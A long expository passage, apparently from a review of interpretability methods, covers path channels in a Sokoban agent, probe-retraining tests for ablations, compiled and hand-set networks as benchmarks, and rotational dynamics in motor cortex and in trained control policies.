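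### Path channels in a Sokoban agent

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with an agent that has the same architecture as the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues probed. The agent has 96 memory channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box, or the agent, will later move from that square in a particular direction. The researchers call these path channels and count 59 of them, including some that combine several directions. They could not interpret 21 of the remaining 37.

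To test this labelling, they erased what chosen channels had stored at each step but let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. This removed the channels' long-term memory but otherwise left them working normally. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

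They then edited channels to change the agent's next move, and compared the results with those from edits along the directions found by probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for agent movement | 20.7% |

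According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moments when it was.

Small grids of weights between the path channels, called plan extension kernels, lengthen a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At walls and other obstacles, the channels receive negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the path until the bad route disappears. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

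The researchers also used this account to design an edit. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short, and making its kernels 1.4 times as strong enabled it to hold longer paths and solve a 40 × 40 level. This is only one level, but because it is so far outside the training conditions, the edit's success is better evidence for the account than another swap on familiar boards would be. The researchers examined one network in detail and found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others.

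This explanation's terms come from hand-written search programs, which also search from both ends and backtrack. But the evidence doesn't depend on passing values between such a program and the network, so an alignment map couldn't have produced the result.

### Removing one direction is not enough

The channel experiments erased whole sets of channels. A more common experiment removes only the direction that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information, so researchers are wrong to infer from a large fall in performance that the network needed the information, or from no fall that it didn't.

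Training a new probe on the activity after the removal tests whether the information is still present. Jiang ran this test on small networks that tracked a hidden state as they read a sequence. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the original probe scored 1.000 before the removal and a new probe scored 1.000 after it. In a network that tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, the scores were 0.987 and 0.988. In both networks, the information was also present in other directions.

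The two-counter controller is a small example of this. Removing z has no effect on the behaviour if the formula for u uses only w, and a large effect if it uses only z. In both cases a new probe can still read the push from w, so neither result shows whether the controller could work without information about the push.

Jiang's alternative is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance or the process reaches a limit. Amnesic probing uses the same erasure method. Removing many directions is damaging in itself, so Jiang compared each result with the effect of removing a random subspace of the same size. On two tasks, odd-or-even counting and combining permutations of three objects, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the full subspace eliminated 78% to 98% of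 their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%.

The results for the tenth combination were more mixed. In one of its four networks, the procedure removed 23 directions and a new probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network still did the task well. Either the network did not need the information at that layer, or the information survived in a non-linear form, which this method doesn't remove. The bracket task was harder to test because the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions, out of only 128 in the layer. Removing 100 random directions was also destructive, so Jiang compared the results at 32 directions.

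Retraining the probe can be misleading in a closed loop. Suppose the experimenter removes z from the integral controller. The object now comes to rest at x = 2d, so a new probe that can read the controller's position input will recover the push perfectly. The removal worked, but the position error now reveals the push. To distinguish this from a failed removal, the experimenter can feed the altered controller the observations recorded before the removal. At rest, these are all zero whatever the push, so the new probe cannot recover it.

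### Size, duration and the same edit on the baseline

A study that edits a policy's memory should also report random edits of the same size, but their effect depends on the size of the memory. If the action depends on a single direction in the memory, a random edit has on average 64% of the effect of an equally large edit along that direction when the memory holds two numbers, but only 7% when it holds 128. An edit could therefore have fourteen times the effect of a random one in a large network and less than twice the effect in a small controller, even though both use their memory in the same way. Random edits can also lie mostly along directions in which the activity hardly varies. Jiang therefore added a stricter comparison, using random directions along which the activity varies about as much as along the probe's direction.

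Experimenters should report how long the edit lasted and track its effect over time. Unlike the integral controller, a policy might estimate the push afresh at each step from its last action and last two observations, and then cancel it. If the push is −0.2 and the experimenter replaces this policy's estimate with 0.3 for one step, the first action is −0.3 and the object moves to −0.5, just as with the integral controller. At the next step the policy computes the correct push again, so the object moves to −0.25 and then −0.125, whereas with the integral controller it drifts to −0.75 and then −0.825. A score based only on the first action would not distinguish between the two controllers' memories.

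The trained policy and the integral controller can be compared because both received the same edit. The edits have to match in meaning, for example by replacing the memory of a push of −0.2 with the memory of a push of 0.3, because the stored numbers don't carry over from one system to the other. If the trained policy's path after the edit closely follows the integral controller's, a two-line rule is enough to explain its response. If the policy recovers in two steps, it must be doing something other than adding up positions, although that could still be a short formula.

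A hand-coded baseline would also have helped to interpret the 40% in the maze study. Many changes to the cheese's location don't alter the best next move, so even complete control over the agent's goal would not change every decision. One could apply the same 200 changes to a short program that stores the cheese's location and follows the shortest path to it. If the program's next move changed in 45% of cases, the 11 channels would account for most of what an edit to the goal could achieve. If it changed in 90%, they would account for less than half.

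## Networks whose weights were set by hand

A hand-set network is a neural network whose weights a person or a compiler wrote without training, and whoever set the weights knows the mechanism. It has the same format as a learned policy, so the same tools run on both. A program that walks to the cheese, by contrast, has no channels or hidden units, so a researcher must decide which of its variables count as internal activity before probing or editing it.

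The integral controller from the earlier examples fits into a recurrent network with one hidden unit, s:

s(t+1) = tanh(s(t) + 0.01x(t)), with u(t) = −0.5x(t) − 10s(t).

The unit stores about a hundredth of z. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so s adds up the positions much as z does. Under a push of 0.3, the object comes to rest at 0.0009 instead of zero. If the unit stored a tenth of z, it would reach the part of tanh that bends, and the object would come to rest at about 0.066. An engineer would therefore keep the activity very small. A trained network might solve the same problem with large, nonlinear responses spread over many units, so the design of this network depends on the engineer's habits as well as the task.

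### From a short program to transformer weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of compiled networks as test subjects for interpretability tools. Its compiler turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each input token, here a single letter. Attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers compute on each position separately. Every layer adds its result to these lists, known as the residual stream.

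One of the programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are an x. Its first variable, is_x, is 1 where the letter is an x and 0 elsewhere. Its second, frac_prevs, is the average of is_x over all positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", the values are:

| Letter | is_x | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0.50 |
| c | 0 | 0.33 |
| x | 1 | 0.50 |

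The compiler first represents the program as a graph, from the letters through is_x to frac_prevs, and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each step separately, using a library of ready-made parts. Computing is_x uses only one position at a time, so that step becomes an MLP. The step that computes frac_prevs needs information from other positions, so it becomes an attention head. This head averages is_x by giving equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones. Finally, the compiler assigns the parts to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

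The finished network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the letters, their positions and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and has to start with attention, so the network has four layers, but the program uses only the middle two.

Because we know the mechanism, we can work out what each tool should find. A linear probe for is_x will score perfectly on the input, before any layer has computed is_x, because one input dimension is already 1 for the letter x and 0 otherwise. Ablation distinguishes the two dimensions. After the first MLP has run, setting the input dimension to zero has no effect, while setting is_x to zero makes the network output zero everywhere.

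### What compiled networks lack

In *INTERPBENCH*, a set of test networks with known mechanisms, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) write that compiled networks, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations, use only a small part of their activity for the task, and have no features in superposition.

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Suppose it stores three features in two dimensions, along arrows 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, with a value of 1, reading along the first arrow gives −0.5, which a unit that cuts off negative values corrects to 0. But if the first and second features both have a value of 1, the reading for the first is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. Compiled networks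 don't have this interference, because each variable has its own dimensions from the first layer to the last, so a tool tested only on compiled networks has not been tested on interference.

Lindner and colleagues tried to produce superposition by compressing their networks. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train a single matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, it dropped the letters a, b and c, which the task doesn't need. It kept mostly separate directions for is_x, frac_prevs and the letter x, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

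Compression can also change the mechanism. Another program sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one and moving it to the corresponding place. The compiled network stores this place as a row of zeros with a single 1. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It apparently stored the place as one number instead, even though it was trained to match the original layer by layer. Anyone who tested a tool on the compressed network, using the original program as the answer key, would have marked a correct finding as a mistake.

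### Training a network to keep a known mechanism

Gupta and colleagues point out that compression also leaves in place any part of the network that is entirely zero. Their remedy is to train a new network, starting from random weights, under interventions that force it to adopt the compiled network's mechanism. They match each working attention head and MLP of the compiled network with a part of the new one, and leave some of the new network's heads unmatched. The training has three goals:

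- *Matched parts:* after the same interchange intervention (swapping in a part's activity from another input's run) in both networks, the outputs should agree.
- *Unmatched parts:* after such a swap in an unmatched part of the new network, the output should stay correct.
- *Behaviour:* without any intervention, the network should give the right answers.

Other researchers had already trained networks with the first and third goals, but without the second, the unmatched parts could also affect the output. Suppose the network has to compute 3x + 2. The matched part could do this correctly while one unmatched part adds x and another subtracts it. The network would always answer correctly, and swapping the matched part would always give the right result, but swapping just one of the unmatched parts would change the output. In tests, the unmatched parts of networks trained without the second goal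 often had large effects.

The benchmark contains 85 networks based on compiled programs. One more network follows a simplified version of the mechanism that earlier researchers proposed for completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Gupta and colleagues evaluated this network and 16 of the others in detail.

On the letter-counting task, the weights in one matrix had a very similar distribution in the new network and an ordinarily trained one, but a very different distribution in the compiled network. The networks were also tested with a circuit-discovery method, which searches for the connections a behaviour depends on, and the activity of every part it rejected was replaced with an average. After this replacement, the new networks' accuracy on 11 tasks tracked that of ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

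This makes the new networks more realistic test subjects, but not in every respect. Each does only one small task, and Gupta and colleagues say this leaves too few features for superposition to show. The known circuits are also less certain than those of a compiled network. Replacing an unmatched part's activity with its average, or with its value on another input, changed at most 9% of the answers. Replacing it with zero sometimes changed far more, and on one task a single unmatched part affected every answer. Zero ablation is unreliable in general, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the known circuits may not be entirely correct.

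They then scored five discovery methods by how well each ranked the connections in the known circuit above the rest. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, some of which used compiled networks, found no significant difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, did poorly. A variant that averages gradients along a path between two inputs did not differ significantly from ACDC.

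The benchmark may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the right result. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching at a disadvantage that they might not have on an ordinary trained policy.

### Handcrafted, trained and untrained networks on one task

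*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) applied one method to all three kinds of network. The task is to identify the quadrant of the plane that contains a point (x, y). In the first layer of one handcrafted network, four units measure how far the point is to the right of, to the left of, below and above the origin. The second layer has one unit for each quadrant. Each unit adds the two measurements that fit its quadrant and subtracts 1.25 times each of the other two. For the point (2, 1), the upper-right unit gets 2 + 1 = 3 and the lower-right unit gets 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The other two units get negative totals, which the network sets to zero. The network chooses the quadrant with the largest value, which here is the upper right.

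The method detects groups of units that depend on each other. It suppresses one or more units by moving the input point until they switch off, which keeps the network in states it can reach. It then tests, over 128 inputs, whether this reliably changes another unit. If suppressing one unit changes another, the two are linked. If suppressing two linked units together affects a third, the three can form a triangle, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Mathematicians call this structure a simplicial complex. The table gives the size of each complex, counting its units, links, triangles and larger groups.

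| Inputs from | Handcrafted | Trained | Three untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| Upper left | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| Lower left | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| Lower right | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

Bleher concludes that the size of a complex does not show that its structure was learned, so the trained network's larger complexes don't establish that training built a much richer mechanism than the handcrafted one. In the last column, five of the twelve untrained complexes are larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant, even though the untrained networks classify points no better than chance. In a second architecture, with three units in the first layer instead of four, no untrained complex was larger than its trained counterpart, but one came close, at 327 against 346. There was only one trained network per architecture, so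 we don't know how much the trained counts would vary.

The handcrafted network helped expose a limitation of the method that nobody would have noticed in a trained network. Its upper-right unit combines the "right" and "above" measurements, so we would expect a triangle connecting these three units. The method finds no triangle because it tests two units together only if one affects the other, and the "right" and "above" units do not affect each other.

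The handcrafted networks made the method look more stable than it is. Bleher used them to choose the statistical settings. Three corrections for multiple testing, and no correction at all, gave the same complexes, because every possible link was either very clear or clearly absent. In the trained networks, the choice of correction changed five of the eight complexes. One of these complexes had 220 links and larger groups without a correction, but only 80 with the strictest one.

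### Reading constructed and learned weights

Some language models can build, edit and analyse neural networks by working directly on the weights, without training. Researchers call this weight-space programming. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 such tasks, including repairing damaged weights, merging two networks into one and finding the largest output a network can produce. The model could write and run programs to analyse the weights, but could not fit anything to data or run the network more than 50 times.

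Some of the networks had learned weights, and others had constructed weights, which a program wrote. Most tasks belong to families that become harder step by step, for example by damaging the weights more severely. The table shows the average pass rate at the easiest and hardest levels.

| Networks | Families | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed weights | 21 | 100% | 100% |
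| Learned weights, answer doesn't depend on unseen data | 6 | 100% | 84% |
| Learned weights, answer depends on unseen data | 20 | 78% | 55% |

The researchers shuffled and rescaled the units of some of the constructed networks to make their design harder to read. In one task, a recurrent network of about 20 units contained six counters. The model had to calculate after how many steps each output would repeat, and the answer could exceed ten trillion. It worked out each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods with arithmetic. For example, counters with periods of 4 and 7 steps start again together every 28 steps. The model solved all 20 instances without running the network.

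One failure involved a network trained to recognise 20 breeds of pet. The model had to rewrite the last layer, without seeing any photographs, to combine the breeds into ten pairs of look-alikes. In all ten instances, it averaged the two breeds' weights, or did something close to that, and failed. Suppose a photograph gives the correct breed a score of 10 and its look-alike 4, while both breeds in another pair score 8. The averages are 7 and 8, so the wrong pair wins. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position would have worked on eight of the ten networks.

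The gap suggests that skill at reading designed networks is a poor predictor of skill at reading trained ones. A comparison of several language models on 30 instances of the harder tasks also suggests this. All five commercial models solved all nine instances with constructed weights, so a test made up only of constructed networks would have ranked them equally. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, their scores ranged from 1 to 14.

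It is less clear that the learned weights themselves cause the difficulty. Every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used learned weights, so the study can't fully separate the two factors. Among instances with learned weights, the model failed 31% when the answer depended on unseen data and 6% when it did not. The researchers also added levels to find where the model began to fail, so the decline is partly a product of the design. The decline may not last, either, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 of the 30 harder instances, while GPT-6 Astra had solved 13.

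Language models may also make hand-set policies much easier to produce. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani cite follow-up work in which language models wrote the weights of a network that steers a real tractor. A researcher could ask a language model for several hand-set networks that implement the same controller in different ways, then check whether a tool gives the same result for all of them.

### Tidy and tangled networks with the same output

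Two networks draw the same skull, one bred and the other a gradient-trained copy. The bred network has a tidy representation, while Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured and entangled. The copy's representation is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one idea, such as the two halves of a symmetric face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

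The same contrast appeared with two other pictures, a butterfly and an apple. In the bred apple network, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side without changing the rest of the apple. In the gradient-trained copy, changing a weight often alters both the stem and the body because the network handles them together. The disorder also appeared in copies that used only a standard type of unit, so the unusual mixture of units in the bred networks does not explain it.

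An evolutionary algorithm, not a person, set the weights of the bred networks, changing weights and adding units from one generation to the next. However, Kumar and colleagues converted the resulting irregular networks into ordinary layered ones by adding units that pass values along unchanged. This resembles compilation and has a similar effect on the network's internals, because many units in the layered skull network repeat earlier ones and only 24 of its patterns are new.

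Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder. In the bred skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later generations could build on it, whereas the copy was trained to match the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce fixed target pictures. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target may matter more than the training method.

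The main objection is still that the study uses few pictures and relies on judgement by eye. The website's users had found thousands of interesting pictures, and earlier research had already shown that many of the networks behind them were well organised. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show in the paper, although they tried to pick representative ones and published the full set. They also give no numerical measure of disorder that others could apply to a new network. Each of their networks learned a single picture, while a policy has to act in many situations, and they themselves suggest that a network trained on many skulls might discover that skulls are symmetric. Their examples therefore don't show how tangled a typical learned policy is.

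### What a tool's success on a hand-set network proves

If a tool can't find the integrator in the one-unit network at the start of this section, there is little reason to trust it on a learned drone policy. Lindner and colleagues accordingly call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar. A tool that passes can find a clean mechanism, but it might still miss the same mechanism in units that also have other functions, or report a clean mechanism in a network that has none.

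Researchers could narrow this gap by making the hand-set network less orderly in stages. They could first add 127 units that hold other variables and mix all 128 with a random invertible matrix, adjusting the surrounding weights to keep the behaviour the same. Next, they could compress the network until the variables overlap, and use interventions to check that the integrator is still present. They could also train a new network under the interventions that Gupta and colleagues used, with some of its units matched to z. The stage at which the tool stops finding the integrator would show what kind of disorder it cannot handle. None of these studies tests interpretability tools in this way on a hand-set controller in a closed loop.

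The last stage would apply the tool to a distilled copy of the controller. If the tool finds no integrator there, it may have missed one, or the copy may store its last action and observation instead, as the rewritten controller does. Unlike in the earlier stages, the mechanism isn't known in advance, so the tool's result can't be checked against it.

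## Rotations and cycles in population activity

Neuroscientists cannot check their explanations against a known mechanism, because nobody designed the brain. For more than a decade they have argued about rotations in the activity of the neurons that control the arm, and both sides have tested their claims by checking whether much simpler systems show the same pattern. Researchers have since found rotations, and a related pattern, in trained robot controllers and game-playing agents.

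### Rotations during reaching

In 2012, Churchland and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex, a brain area that controls voluntary movement, while monkeys reached along different paths. The firing rates of 218 neurons at any moment can be treated as a point in 218-dimensional space, with one coordinate per neuron. During a reach, this point tended to rotate, and the direction was the same whichever way the arm moved.

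Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, found similar rotations in two people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets with a finger on a touchpad. The analysis, called jPCA, came from the monkey study:

1. Average the activity over repeated trials of the same condition (here, the same target), then subtract the average across all conditions.
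2. Keep only the six main directions of variation, which gives a list X of six numbers at each moment.
3. Fit the equation Ẋ = MX, where Ẋ is the rate of change of X and the matrix M must be skew-symmetric, meaning that Mᵀ = −M.

In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix gives ẋ₁ = −ωx₂ and ẋ₂ = ωx₁, so the state moves in a circle at angular speed ω. In six dimensions, it gives rotations in three separate planes. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in Ẋ that the fitted matrix explains. The strongest plane contained 61% of the variance in one participant's activity and 27% in the other's, compared with an average of 28% in the monkeys.

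In the older view of motor cortex, each neuron's firing represents some feature of the movement, such as its direction. Pandarinath and colleagues write that this view predicts only expansion and contraction. They take the rotations as evidence that preparation sets the starting point of the activity, which then evolves by fixed rules. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* describes one version of this idea, in which the motor cortex contains oscillators of various frequencies and combines their outputs into the pattern each muscle needs.

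Since jPCA looks for rotations, it might find them in any sufficiently complicated data. Pandarinath and colleagues therefore repeated three shuffle tests from the monkey study. In the main test, they inverted each electrode's pattern in a random half of the conditions, and did this 300 times. The individual patterns stayed as complicated as before, but the rotations were no longer visible and the score fell sharply. The other two tests broke the link between activity before and during a movement, but some rotation could survive them because they left the relations between electrodes largely intact.

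### Rotations from a sequence of responses

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed the monkey data from 218 neurons and 108 conditions. They found that the neurons reached their peak rates in a fairly consistent order across reaches. This order is enough to produce a rotation. For example, if one neuron's rate follows a cosine and another's follows a sine, the second peaks a quarter of a cycle after the first, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

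They then simulated 218 neurons that had only their number in common with the motor cortex data. Each neuron's response was a single bump, which peaked 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's and had a random height in each condition. jPCA returned only noise at first, but it returned circles when the whole sequence began at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the other half. It returned no circles when all the neurons peaked together, even with three different onsets.

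The noise in the first simulation comes from subtracting the average across conditions. If the sequence has the same timing in every condition, the subtraction removes it and leaves only the random differences in height. If the sequence starts at different times in two groups of conditions, the average matches neither group, so part of the sequence remains in both. Lebedev and colleagues confirmed that jPCA also finds circles in the first simulation without the subtraction.

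Their last demonstration is less convincing. They used ordinary regression to map the monkey recordings onto a circle or a figure of eight, and the fit held even for conditions they had left out. But a regression from 218 neurons to two coordinates has 436 weights and is given a target for every moment, whereas a skew-symmetric matrix for six dimensions has 15 free parameters and can't be fitted to a chosen shape such as a figure of eight.

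### Two null hypotheses

The shuffle tests and the simulations seem to conflict because they test different null hypotheses. The main shuffle test checks whether jPCA would find rotations in neurons with complicated responses but no consistent relation to one another. In the earlier example of the cosine and sine neurons, flipping the sign of the sine neuron in half of the conditions makes the point circle one way in that half and the other way in the rest. No single matrix M fits both, so the score drops to zero. The shuffle destroys both the firing order and any dynamics behind it.

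A sequence of responses alone would therefore pass the shuffle test. The simulations show that rotations require only a consistent order. Both results can be correct. The rotations in motor cortex are not an artefact of the method, but a shared input that reaches the neurons at different times would also produce them, so they are not evidence of internal dynamics in particular. Lebedev and colleagues did not show that internal dynamics are absent, however, since a population that generated its own rotation would also fire in a consistent order.

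Later researchers made the null hypotheses stricter. One method, tensor maximum entropy, generates artificial recordings that are random except that they have the same covariances across neurons, times and conditions as the real ones. The artificial recordings are as smooth as the real ones, and their neurons share activity patterns in the same way, so the real activity passes the test only if it rotates more than those properties predict.

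Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, developed the sequence idea into a mathematical account. In their model, neuron j responds with

exp(−((t − bj − a)/σ)²),

a bump of width σ that peaks at time bj + a, so a wave of activity travels through the population. If b is zero, all the neurons peak together and the rotation collapses. If b is very large, no two neurons are active at the same time and the rotation also disappears. In between, each neuron's activity is correlated with that of its neighbours in the sequence, and the main directions of variation turn out to be sine waves with different periods, which bend the path of the activity into a curve. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that a travelling wave is sufficient for rotation within one condition but not necessary. For many conditions to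 rotate together, the differences between conditions must also be large compared with the variation within each.

They found a wave in all five of their datasets, 59 recordings in total. The wave is weak evidence on its own, because sorting any set of neurons by peak time produces something that looks like one. The stronger evidence is that the order found from the average largely persists in individual conditions, as it did in the 2019 reanalysis. Processing choices also matter. In one set of recordings made during grasping, whether activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, appeared to rotate depended on whether the spikes were smoothed by 10 or 20 milliseconds.

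### Feedback from the arm

Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, 2021) tested whether a wave of activity could come from the arm. They trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units and received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a delay of 50 milliseconds. In the posture task, one of eight loads pushed the hand about 3 centimetres away, and the network had to bring it back with no input except these sensory signals. In the reaching task, the network moved the hand to a target after a "go" signal.

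They also trained networks without connections between units in the same layer. These networks can't generate a changing pattern by themselves, so any rotation must come from their inputs. The networks moved the arm in much the same way, although the time they took to reach a target varied more. The table gives the R² of the skew-symmetric fit.

| Signal | Posture task | Reaching task |
|---|---|---|
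| Output layer, with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Output layer, without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Joint angles and velocities | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Muscle activity | 0.02 | 0.03 |

All four output-layer scores were significantly higher than those of maximum-entropy surrogates. For example, the surrogates for the recurrent network had a median score of 0.27 in the posture task.

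Kalidindi and colleagues attribute the rotation in the joint signals partly to a time lag. When a load hits the arm, its velocity changes first and its position follows, whatever the direction of the push. When the networks had to follow a target moving at constant speed, this relation no longer held, and the score fell to 0.13 with or without recurrent connections. The low scores for tracking and for muscle activity also show that jPCA does not find strong rotations in every signal.

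Results were similar in monkeys doing a similar posture task. The fit had an R² of 0.41 for 553 neurons in motor cortex and 0.49 for 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal areas, which process signals from the body. Joint motion also showed rotations, but muscle activity did not. A pattern generator confined to motor cortex would not by itself explain the rotations in somatosensory and parietal areas.

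These results don't rule out internal dynamics. Complex activity in the motor cortex begins 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, before there is any feedback from the movement, and the model doesn't reproduce it. The results also depended on how the networks' random initial weights were chosen. When the networks received the hand's position and velocity instead of the joints', the recurrent network's score in the posture task was only 0.20 with one initialization scheme and 0.50 with another.

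### A feedback law with two terms

The networks without recurrent connections are a good baseline for claims about recurrence, but they were trained. A hand-coded controller can show whether rotation requires training. The table covers the invented point-mass controller from the section on probes, whose force on the object is −(10x + 11v), and two versions with other gains. It gives the R² over the whole recovery after the object is knocked to the left or right. The position and velocity terms count as the controller's activity, and each is scaled by its range, as in jPCA.

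| Force | R² of the rotation | Motion after the knock |
|---|---|---|
| −(x + 0.1v) | 0.99 | Swings back and forth for a long time |
| −(x + v) | 0.58 | Overshoots slightly and settles |
| −(10x + 11v) | 0.13 | Returns without overshooting |

Activity in these controllers rotates because the object's position lags behind its velocity, even though none of them has a memory, a rhythm or any trained weights. The amount of rotation depends on how heavily the controller damps the motion. The controller with the highest score is also the worst at bringing the object to rest.

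A score of 0.58 from two signals isn't directly comparable with a score from 500 units. Kalidindi and colleagues found the surrogate test unreliable for fewer than about 30 signals, so they compared the six muscles with equally small samples of network units. A researcher could do the same for a hand-coded controller.

### Cycles in recurrent policies

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, looked for a different pattern, the limit cycle, which is a closed loop that a system repeats and returns to after a small disturbance. They trained agents to find a goal in 10 × 10 mazes, where they could see only the nearest squares, and to play several simple video games. They used three recurrent architectures and two training methods, PPO and evolution strategies, a method that improves the weights by testing random variations of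 them. When an agent reached the goal, the environment put it back at the start without resetting its memory.

Once an agent had worked out a maze, it repeated the same route, and its hidden state traced the same closed loop each time. To test stability, the researchers ran each agent twice, slightly disturbing the second run, and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between the runs grew per step. This average was mostly negative for trained agents, meaning the gap shrank, and positive for networks with random weights. In two games with moving opponents or prey, the hidden state sometimes took much longer to recover.

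Li, Wu and colleagues also prove that such loops are to be expected. Suppose the observations repeat every T steps, and each step multiplies the distance between any two memory states by at most λ, where λ is below 1. Each full period then multiplies that distance by at most λ^T, so every starting state converges to the same loop. The proof doesn't assume training, so it applies equally to a hand-written fading average of recent observations.

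Even the integral controller from the earlier example passes the stability test. Under the push that reverses at every step, its stored sum z settles into a cycle between about 0.1 and −0.1. A disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 0.77 per step on average, which has a natural logarithm of −0.26. The rhythm comes from the push rather than from anything the designer built into the controller.

A memory could passively echo a repeating environment, so the researchers started one agent's network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from a known route. Many states settled into stable loops that produced the wrong actions, and only some of the loops produced the actions needed to continue the route. This is good evidence that the loops in working agents are more than echoes. But any controller that acts on its memory and repeats a successful route must also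 produce the right actions, so the test can't distinguish a trained policy from a hand-coded one.

Similar routes also had similar loops. The comparison used canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that match best. For trained agents, the correlation stayed above 0.7 in all ten of the leading combinations. For a baseline of random hidden states adjusted to produce the same actions, it fell rapidly after the third. This rules out the actions alone as an explanation for the match. However, the random states were drawn afresh at every step and contained nothing else about the observations. A program that stored a fading record of the squares it had visited would probably have much higher correlations than the random states, because similar routes pass through similar squares.

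An intervention gives stronger evidence that the agents use this structure. A maze agent received a hidden state from a loop it had already learned, with everything except the best-matched combinations randomised. It typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising only the best-matched combinations removed this advantage.

None of these baselines is a hand-coded rhythmic controller. A gait generator would be a useful addition because its designer specifies the cycle. In the simplest kind, a disturbance shifts the phase permanently, so the stability score would be zero instead of negative. A trained policy that recovers its timing must therefore be using something other than a free-running clock. Holding the observations constant would further separate the explanations, because the gait generator would keep cycling while a memory driven by repeating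 observations would stop.

### Rotations in a robot arm

*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm with up to 12 independently controlled artificial muscles. A recurrent network with 512 units learned to control the arm in simulation with the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC, then moved the tip of the real arm to within 5 millimetres of its targets on average. Activity in the network's recurrent layer rotated more strongly than in maximum-entropy surrogates, but the input layer and the muscle commands did not show such rotations. *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* had already reported rotations in another controller trained by reinforcement learning.

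Activity rotated much less clearly in networks without recurrence than in recurrent ones, and the non-recurrent networks also controlled the arm less well. This appears to conflict with the results of Kalidindi and colleagues, possibly because the two studies gave their non-recurrent networks different inputs. Kalidindi and colleagues' network received the simulated arm's joint velocities, while Chen and colleagues' received only positions, angles and muscle lengths from the robot's sensors. A network without memory can't compute velocity from a single position, so the missing velocity could explain both the weaker rotations and the poorer control, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

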